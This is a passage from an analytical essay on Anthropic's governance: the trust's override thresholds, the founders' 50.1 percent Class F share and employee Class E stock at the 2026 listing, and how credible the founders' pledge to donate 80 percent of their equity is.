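| Can the founders block a change alone? | Yes | No |
| Can Amazon and Google block one together? | Only with over 15% of Class A | Yes |

Reaching 85 percent is much harder than blocking it. If every share had a vote, the founders, Amazon and Google would together have about 31 percent. They would need another 54 percentage points, or nearly four fifths of everyone else's votes.

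The rule also counted all outstanding votes, so a stockholder who didn't vote was in effect voting no. A private company can phone its main investors, but a listed company has many small stockholders who are harder to reach. If a fifth of the votes went uncast, even unanimous support among the rest would reach only 80 percent. An 85 percent threshold would therefore be almost impossible to meet in a listed company.

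Giving new votes to allies could help, which is why the blogger asked how Anthropic could issue or transfer voting stock. The model charter from NVCA, the American venture capital association, includes notes on a clause that lets a board create new series of preferred stock without another stockholder vote. Even with such a clause, supporters who held 80 of 100 votes would need 34 new ones to pass 85 percent, so Anthropic would have to enlarge its voting stock by about a third. The certificate also required Anthropic to give the trust five days to intervene before any sale or transfer of stock carrying half or more of the votes. The blogger would have preferred a threshold of 2 percent.

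The vote by groups was easier to win. Suppose a company's founders hold 25 percent of the votes through common stock, employees and others hold another 25 percent through common stock, Series A investors hold 5 percent and later investors 45 percent. The higher thresholds would require 18.75 percentage points from the founders, 2.5 from the Series A investors and 33.75 from the later investors, a total of 55 percent of all votes. The lower thresholds would require slightly more than 37.5 percent. Employees would have no say under either set of thresholds.

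Still, no single group could force a change this way. With equal stakes, six of the seven founders had to agree to meet the 75 percent threshold. The holders of Series A stock could also refuse. The investors who bought that stock for $124 million in 2021 included the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds work on AI safety. If people like Tallinn still held most of it, founders and later investors who cared only about profit would have had to persuade them first.

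### The charge that the trust was powerless

Before anyone outside Anthropic had published these thresholds, the AI Lab Watch blogger argued that the trust might be powerless because a few profit-minded investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough stock to remove its powers. The investors might not even have to try, because trustees who knew they could lose their powers would avoid annoying them. The blogger also inferred from Anthropic's silence about the details that they were probably bad.

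The certificate's voting rules address the first complaint quite well. Outside investors could not win the vote by groups without votes from most of the founders' stock, and they would probably have needed several founders to reach 85 percent in the other vote. These requirements also make it harder for an activist fund to buy up shares, end the trust and profit from a less cautious company. The founders also could not remove the trust without investors' votes.

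The second complaint still has some merit, because the founders and the largest investors talk to each other and could make their displeasure clear without a vote. But the trustees only need to fear threats that someone could carry out. Carrying one out would require meeting a high threshold and holding a board vote, so the trustees could be fairly stubborn.

The blogger called the certificate's lack of serious problems "a small positive update" and later tentatively judged the thresholds "super reasonable". If Anthropic kept quiet about terms that turned out to be reasonable, its silence about the trust agreement is weaker evidence of bad terms than the blogger had supposed. It is still some evidence, because the agreement could weaken the trust in ways that don't appear in the certificate.

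The blogger asked Anthropic to publish the agreement, or to let a trusted outsider read it in confidence and say whether it raised major concerns. That would have been a small burden on the company. The blogger also asked Anthropic to announce important changes to the trust promptly. The listing partly meets that request, because American listed companies must report amendments to their charters.

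### Why Anthropic wanted a failsafe

Morley and colleagues defend the stockholders' power as "a kind of failsafe" in case the trustees act badly. The trustees choose their own successors, so no outsider can vote them out. In the first half of 2026, only three were in office. If they decided by majority, two people with no stake in the company could have chosen most of its directors. Investors had good reason to want some protection against bad decisions by the trustees.

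The lawyers also explain that the threshold rises because Anthropic would learn from experience whether the trust worked, and would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful. Such a schedule makes sense for an experiment, and an insincere founder would be less likely to choose it, because it makes the trust harder to escape as the company becomes more valuable.

Stockholders can use the failsafe whether or not the trustees have done anything wrong. They could use it against trustees who held back a profitable model for good reasons, as well as against trustees who were stealing from the company. Anthropic could have required a court to find misconduct first, or made stockholders wait a year between the vote and the change. It could also have required the consent of a public official, as Danish law does for important changes to a foundation's charter. Any of these conditions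 would have made good trustees safer while still protecting investors from bad ones.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's. Fortune reported in June 2026 that they see the investors' power to end the trust as the main difference between the two. An orderly vote seems better than a mass threat to resign like the one at OpenAI in 2023. Investors may also be more willing to put up with the trustees in ordinary cases if they know they can remove them in an extreme one.

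### The 2026 rules on founders and employees

Anthropic had to revise these rules for its listing, if only because investors' preferred stock normally becomes ordinary stock when a company goes public. CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* (24 September 2026) said that the company was asking shareholders to approve a new structure. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the seven drafts of the registration statement and finds that the first had no special share for the founders and that Anthropic added one in a later amendment.

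If the new structure materially altered the trust's rights, the 2023 rules required approval from either the trustees and stockholders together or a supermajority of stockholders alone. The directors and trustees could no longer approve it by themselves, because nearly two years earlier the trust had gained the right to elect most of the board.

The listing also introduced Class E stock for employees other than the founders, which carries votes only on what Anthropic calls "certain limited matters". stol.it's *Anthropic plant vor Börsengang Gründerstimmenmehrheit*, a German-language report from September, described the planned class as a deciding vote on particular questions. Mowshowitz, who read the full filing, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees". Presumably, overruling the trust is one of those matters, and the founders need the Class E votes to do it.

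On this reading, if the founders wanted to override the trust, they would now do so with employees rather than investors. Many employees joined Anthropic because of its mission, and some of them know more about its models than any trustee does. They might refuse to overrule trustees who stopped a release because of a real danger, and they would be among the first to notice if the trustees behaved absurdly.

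On the other hand, employees have money at stake because they own ordinary stock as well as Class E shares, which pay nothing. They also work for the founders, who influence whom the company hires, promotes and dismisses. OpenAI's employees had no votes in 2023 and had to threaten to resign to get their chief executive back. Anthropic's employees could vote with their founders in a similar dispute without risking their jobs.

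Libnanews reports that the company holding the founders' Class F share needs more than a simple majority of the seven founders for some decisions. If overruling the trust is one of those decisions, a few dissenting founders could block it.

### If the Class T stock ends

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T stock will cease to exist or pass to someone else. A Reuters report on the Utah news site KSL quotes the reason given in the filing, which is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone with no duty to Anthropic's mission acquired the stock, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. But those provisions give directors wide discretion, and the public has no known way to enforce them.

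Who chose the directors would then depend on whether the founders still had their Class F share. If the Class T stock ended before that share did and nothing replaced it, the founders could presumably elect the whole board, because their share carries a majority of the votes. They would gain more than anyone else from an override, so their consent would be a poor safeguard against a bad one, and the employees would be the only real check.

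If the Class F share ended and the trust later lost its stock, ordinary stockholders would elect every director. The board would by then have three groups of directors serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year, so a hostile buyer would normally have to win two annual elections to gain a majority. This would slow a takeover but would do little to keep directors focused on safety if most stockholders had lost interest in it.

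Delaware's courts may offer the trust some protection. Legal 500 observes that in Delaware any step that affects a founder's control now attracts a lawsuit. Cloudflare's founders are in court because they tried to increase their control seven years after their company went public. Anthropic's founders could expect a similar suit if they ended the trust and took over its board seats. But stockholders usually sue to protect the value of their shares, and few of them might defend a trust that had just delayed a profitable model.

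### What an amendment clause proves

Almost every Delaware company can change its charter. By default, the board proposes an amendment and a majority of the outstanding votes approves it. Investors' special rights can also be changed, in some charters with the consent of 60 percent of the preferred stock. A founder who wanted a trust that nobody could alter would have to ask investors to accept whatever future trustees did, and they would probably refuse.

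Committed and uncommitted founders would both include an amendment clause, so an observer learns almost nothing from it about whether the founders are committed. If 95 percent of committed founders and 99 percent of uncommitted ones would include the clause, an observer who was 50 percent confident that the founders were committed would be 49 percent confident after seeing it.

The size of the required vote is better evidence that the founders meant to be bound. A founder who expected to want a way out would prefer the Delaware default to a threshold of 85 percent of all votes, and would not want to need the agreement of the trust's own directors as well. The vote by groups weakens this evidence because it could succeed with much less overall support, but it was still more demanding than the law requires.

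The distribution of votes is more troubling. The 2023 rules protected the trust from investors acting without the founders, and from founders acting without investors. They were weakest when the two groups agreed, which is most likely when a lot of money depends on a model that directors chosen by the trustees want to delay. Only the board vote could then block them, and only if the trust had filled its seats and the trust agreement offered no easier route. The rules evidently did not stop the founders from renegotiating, since they secured new terms in their own favor in 2026.

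Anthropic told the public in 2023 that stockholders could override the trust and that the required vote would rise, but it left out the numbers. It was more open in 2026, when it described the special classes of stock on the cover of its filing, though securities law largely required this. Legal 500 advises founders to settle questions of control before they sell the first public share and to disclose them prominently, so that investors can factor them into the price. People who joined Anthropic in 2023 because they trusted the arrangement had less information, unless they ordered the certificate from Delaware.

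## The Anthropic founders' voting share and their pledge to give wealth away

When Anthropic listed in November 2026, its seven founders gained a majority of the votes on general shareholder matters while owning about an eighth of the company. They have also promised to give most of their shares to charity. The voting terms let them keep their votes after donating the shares, so the donations would reduce their wealth but not their voting power.

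### How the Class F share works

Founder LLC, the seven founders' company, holds Anthropic's single Class F share. The share has no claim on profits but carries 50.1 percent of the general stockholder vote, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that Anthropic knows of no direct precedent for its structure among public companies.

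The percentage stays fixed because the Class F share's votes increase as Anthropic issues more Class A shares. If stockholders hold 8 billion Class A shares, the Class F share carries about 8.03 billion votes. If Anthropic issues another 2 billion Class A shares, the Class F share carries about 10.04 billion votes. The company can therefore sell new stock without weakening the founders' control.

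Each continuing founder has one vote in Founder LLC, regardless of how many shares they own, according to Financial Express. A majority decides how to cast the whole 50.1 percent, so four founders can outvote the other three and every public stockholder combined. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* calls even seven people a "concerningly small" group. It also notes that Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member.

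If the founders failed to reach a majority, for instance because one had left and the other six split evenly, the Class F votes would split in the same proportion as the Class A votes (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If 70 percent of the Class A votes favored a merger, 70 percent of the Class F votes would too. A deadlock among the founders would therefore leave the decision to ordinary stockholders.

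Founders can lose their places in Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being dismissed for cause, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. At least three founders must keep their places, and therefore a minimum number of shares, for the arrangement to continue. Lichtenberg reports that the Class F share ends once there have been fewer than three for 90 days. The Straits Times, which describes a draft filing from September, says that founders' successors also count towards the three. If the final terms kept that rule, the arrangement could continue after the founders themselves have gone.

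When the Class F share ends, Class A stockholders will elect the directors whom the founders now choose. The trust will keep its own seats because the Class T share does not expire. Mowshowitz therefore expects the founders largely to run Anthropic until enough of them have left, and the trust to run it after that.

### How small a stake can direct the vote

Financial Express lists the seven founders' Class A holdings as of 30 September 2026, which add up to 1.702 billion shares. This total somewhat overstates what they own, because it includes certain options and unvested shares and, in Dario Amodei's case, other people's shares that he votes by proxy. Each founder then sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering, leaving the group with about 1.678 billion.

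Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) reports about 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the offering, which fits the company's value of $1.1 trillion at the offer price. The banks that managed the offering then bought another 147 million shares under an option, bringing the total to about 13.35 billion. The founders hold 12.6 percent of that total, or about 9 percent counting all employee options, unvested shares and shares reserved for future grants.

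The founders also hold roughly 22 percent of the Class A shares, and the votes from those shares add about 11 percentage points to the 50.1 percent. This gives the founders about 61 percent of the general vote when they all agree. Zuckerberg also has about 61 percent of the votes at Meta, with about 13 percent of the equity, but he does not need three colleagues to agree before he uses them.

The table shows the smallest stake in the company that a deciding group of founders could own. It divides the smallest holdings after the sale by the total number of outstanding shares.

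| Founders left in the company | Votes needed | Combined stake now | Combined stake after each gives away 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | Four | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| Five | Three | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| Three | Two | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Two | The share ends after 90 days | | |

Lichtenberg reports that founders can give away 98 percent of their shares and keep a say in the controlling vote. Each founder's remaining 2 percent would be about 4.8 million shares, worth around $400 million at the offer price. Four founders with holdings of that size would together own 0.14 percent of Anthropic and could still direct a majority of the votes.

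### What the founders decide and what the trust decides

The general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the trust elects the other four. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) adds that one of the trust's four seats has "an additional approval requirement", which supports the earlier report that the trust needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to fill that seat.

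| Decision | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Electing three directors, including Dario and Daniela Amodei | The founders, through the Class F share |
| Electing three other directors | The trust |
| Electing the seventh director | The trust, with further approval |
| Appointing or dismissing the chief executive | The board |
| Releasing or delaying a model | Management, under the board |
| Merging the company | The board first, then a stockholder vote that the founders control |
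| Choosing new trustees | The existing trustees |

Delaware law normally requires the board to approve a merger before stockholders vote on it, so the trust's directors can block a sale that the founders want by refusing to propose it. The founders can also vote down a sale that those directors support.

Dario Amodei has less personal power under these terms than most founders with special shares. He has one of the seven votes, and any four of his co-founders could remove him from the board, though they could not dismiss him as chief executive. Even with his sister's support, he needs two more founders to direct the Class F share. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever feared that Musk would gain "absolute control" of OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders avoided giving any one founder that kind of control.

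### The terms of the listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its marketed range of $70 to $78. Trading began the next day and the sale closed on 20 November. Anthropic (2026) reported a final total of 1.127 billion shares sold, including the banks' extra shares, which makes the public sale worth about $93.5 billion.

Seven companies privately bought another $26 billion of stock, all of it non-voting Class N. Five of the buyers already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales together.

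Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. By 25 November they had fallen to $82.79, slightly below the offer price, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*.

The founders sold about 1.4 percent of their holdings, and each received $280 million before fees and taxes. According to The Tech Portal, they cannot freely sell the rest for up to 365 days, while most other holders have to wait up to 180 days.

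### Recovering power or protecting the mission

In September, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the new stock was meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure. It would give Anthropic's leaders extra votes for the first time. On the less charitable reading, the founders accepted limits while Anthropic was young and took back power once investors were desperate to buy its shares. They also made the change shortly before the public could vote on it.

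But most of this power came from outside investors rather than the trust, which still elects four directors. Without the Class F share, the founders would have about 22 percent of the general vote, and other Class A stockholders would have the rest. Those stockholders could remove the Amodeis from the board or vote for a takeover. They might also want to weaken the trust if it limited profit. The Class F share prevents them from doing any of this without the founders' agreement, so in some conflicts it protects the trust too.

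Anthropic warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions that hurt its financial results. It says in its filing that it has chosen not to build image and video generators so it can use the computing power for research and safety. A fund that wanted faster growth could reasonably object to that choice, but could not force a change by winning a shareholder vote.

The trust already elects most of the board, which weakens the argument that the Class F share protects the mission. Outside stockholders could have won three seats at most, so the share does more to secure the founders' own seats than to keep investors from controlling the board. The founders could also have given the 50.1 percent to the trust. That would have protected the company from takeovers just as well, though it would have given nearly all formal power to five part-time trustees who choose their own successors. Anthropic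 says it chose the founders because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

Outside shareholders can also push a company to be more careful. A Reuters report in The Straits Times gives the example of Meta, which for years resisted shareholder activists who raised concerns about children's safety. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns. If Anthropic's founders became careless, investors who wanted more caution would have no more power to vote them out than investors who wanted less.

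The Class F share also doesn't free Anthropic from its obligations to suppliers. Anthropic has about $900 billion of contractual commitments, mostly for computing, and $70.7 billion is due within the 12 months after September 2026. It can easily pay that from its cash and the proceeds of the listing, but about another $380 billion is due before the end of 2030. Hindustan Times reports that Dario Amodei promised on the day of the listing to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe. A long delay would reduce the revenue Anthropic needs to pay its suppliers, even if no shareholder could vote against the delay.

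The founders probably wanted both personal power and protection for the mission. Equal votes and the rule for deadlocks are hard to explain if they wanted only power, since a chief executive in Dario Amodei's position could have asked for much more. But if they had wanted only to protect the mission, they would have had less reason to let themselves keep their votes after disposing of nearly all their stock. Whatever their motives, their voting share replaces some of the trust's outside check with reliance on seven particular people.

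### Investors and governance scholars

Large investors have long opposed unequal voting rights, but they seldom refuse to buy shares in a company they want to own. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available. Many of them may have disliked the voting terms and bought anyway, so the demand shows only that the terms did not deter enough investors to hurt the offering.

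Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 percent, according to Zinner, but both hold mainly non-voting stock. They also have commercial contracts with Anthropic, though there is no evidence that any supplier has used such a contract to put pressure on the company.

The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include large American pension funds, wants companies to end unequal voting rights within seven years of listing. The Class F share has no such time limit, so it could last for 30 years if three founders keep working at Anthropic that long.

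The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019) that people who control a company with a small stake bear little of the cost of their bad decisions, and that the problem gets worse as the stake shrinks. If Anthropic wasted $10 billion, four founders would lose about $720 million between them now, but only about $140 million after giving away 80 percent of their shares. They would then have less financial reason to prevent the waste, although they might still care about their charities' losses and their own reputations.

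This argument assumes that the people in control ought to maximise the value of the company. Anthropic's founders say that they will sometimes put safety first, and the smaller their stake, the less of their own money they lose by doing so. But a smaller stake also means they lose less when they spend the company's money on things that serve neither investors nor the public.

### The promise to give away 80 percent

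Dario Amodei announced in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate "80% of our wealth". The stock market filing describes a slightly narrower pledge to dedicate 80 percent of their personal Anthropic equity to charitable causes.

The difference is small for now, because Anthropic stock presumably makes up nearly all of the founders' wealth, but it could become important later. On a literal reading of the filing, founders who sell shares and invest the money elsewhere might not have to give any of it away, because it is no longer Anthropic equity. Under the wording in the essay, 80 percent of the proceeds would still go to charity. Each founder has already raised $280 million, so that would be $224 million each before fees and taxes.

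The company's documents describe the pledge as a voluntary intention that the founders can revoke and have no legal duty to carry out, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic七位创始人IPO套现近20亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage. American courts sometimes enforce a promise to a charity, especially if the charity has relied on it. But the founders named no charity in the pledge, so it is hard to see who could sue to enforce it. Yvon Chouinard's family, by contrast, cannot simply take back the Patagonia shares it gave away.

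If the founders keep the pledge, they will give away about 1.34 billion shares, worth $111 billion at the offer price, and each will keep about $4 billion.

The founders are not known to have published a total for their gifts so far, but most of the giving still lies ahead. If they had already given away 80 percent of their shares, they would have had to start with about 8.5 billion shares, more than three fifths of all that now exist. That is implausible because the company had sold so much stock to investors. Restrictions on sales may also slow their giving, so modest gifts in the first year would be weak evidence of whether they mean to keep the pledge.

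Anthropic has separately put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. All of Anthropic's stockholders bore that cost, so it should not count towards what the founders promised to give personally.

### How well people keep such promises

The best-known comparison is the Giving Pledge, whose signers, including Altman, promise to give away at least half of their wealth. It is not legally binding either. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning American research group that favors higher taxes on the rich, examined the pledge's record in *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025).

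The institute found that 32 of the 57 American individuals and couples who signed in 2010 were still billionaires. Their combined wealth had nearly quadrupled since they signed, before adjusting for inflation. Only one living couple, Laura and John Arnold, had given away enough to meet the pledge. The institute judged that eight of 22 signers who had died had met it.

These figures are discouraging but do not prove that most signers are breaking their word. Living signers can still leave the money in their wills, and researchers cannot see every private gift or estate. The organisation behind the pledge has disputed the findings, saying they rest on incomplete data. Still, eight out of 22 is a poor result among the signers who have died, and a reason not to treat a pledge as a gift.

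The institute's figures also show why a pledge to give away a percentage gets harder to keep as wealth grows. Suppose a founder has $20 billion in shares that rise by 10 percent a year, and he gives away $1 billion annually. After ten years he will have given $10 billion and still be richer than when he started. To reach 80 percent, he must give faster than his fortune grows or hand over the shares themselves in large blocks.

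Anthropic's founders may be more likely than most billionaires to keep their pledge to give wealth away. They made it together, so a founder who broke it would have to explain the decision to six colleagues. They also put it in a securities filing, where a false statement about their present intentions could bring legal trouble. But a founder who sincerely intends to give now could later decide not to, and the company has warned readers that this may happen.

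Founders could also meet the terms of the pledge without giving up much influence. A gift to a private foundation counts as charitable even if the donor controls the foundation and it spends the money slowly. Someone who wants power more than comfort may not sacrifice much by giving $16 billion to his own foundation.

### Two different bargains

Anthropic's founders kept their shares, gained votes and promised most of the money to charity, while Altman never took shares in OpenAI. His sacrifice took effect at once, but the founders have hardly begun to give their money away. They can also cancel their pledge without anyone's approval, whereas Altman would need OpenAI's board to grant him equity.

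But Anthropic's founders knew much better what they were promising than Altman knew what he was refusing in 2019. Their shares were worth billions when they made the pledge, so it would be stronger evidence of their values if they had paid it. By the logarithmic formula for the value of money, someone whose wealth is all in Anthropic stock loses about 1.6 units by giving away 80 percent of it. Altman, with $3.1 billion, loses about 2.4 units by going without a $30 billion stake. His sacrifice is therefore larger at 2026 prices, if he could really have had the stake.

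Anthropic's founders would probably do more for charity by keeping their pledge than Altman did by not taking shares in OpenAI. His choice left every other stockholder with a slightly larger portion of the company. The OpenAI Foundation, with 26 percent, got about a quarter of that benefit, and the rest went to Microsoft, other investors and employees. Anthropic's founders would send all of the pledged $111 billion to charitable causes.

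The two bargains also create different temptations. If a delay for safety cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, each founder would lose about $2 billion. A founder certain to give away 80 percent of their wealth would personally lose only $400 million of that, but might worry about the $1.6 billion charities would lose. Altman has little of his own money at stake in such a decision at OpenAI. He is also paid far less than Dario Amodei, who received nearly $18 million for 2025, largely in stock and options.

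Neither bargain required the founders to give up their jobs or most of their influence. Altman kept a board seat that did not require him to own shares, and Anthropic's founders can give away nearly all their shares and still keep a majority of the general vote. Outsiders will at least be able to track some of the gifts, because Dario and Daniela Amodei, as directors of a listed company, must report gifts of their Anthropic shares to the securities regulator within two business days.
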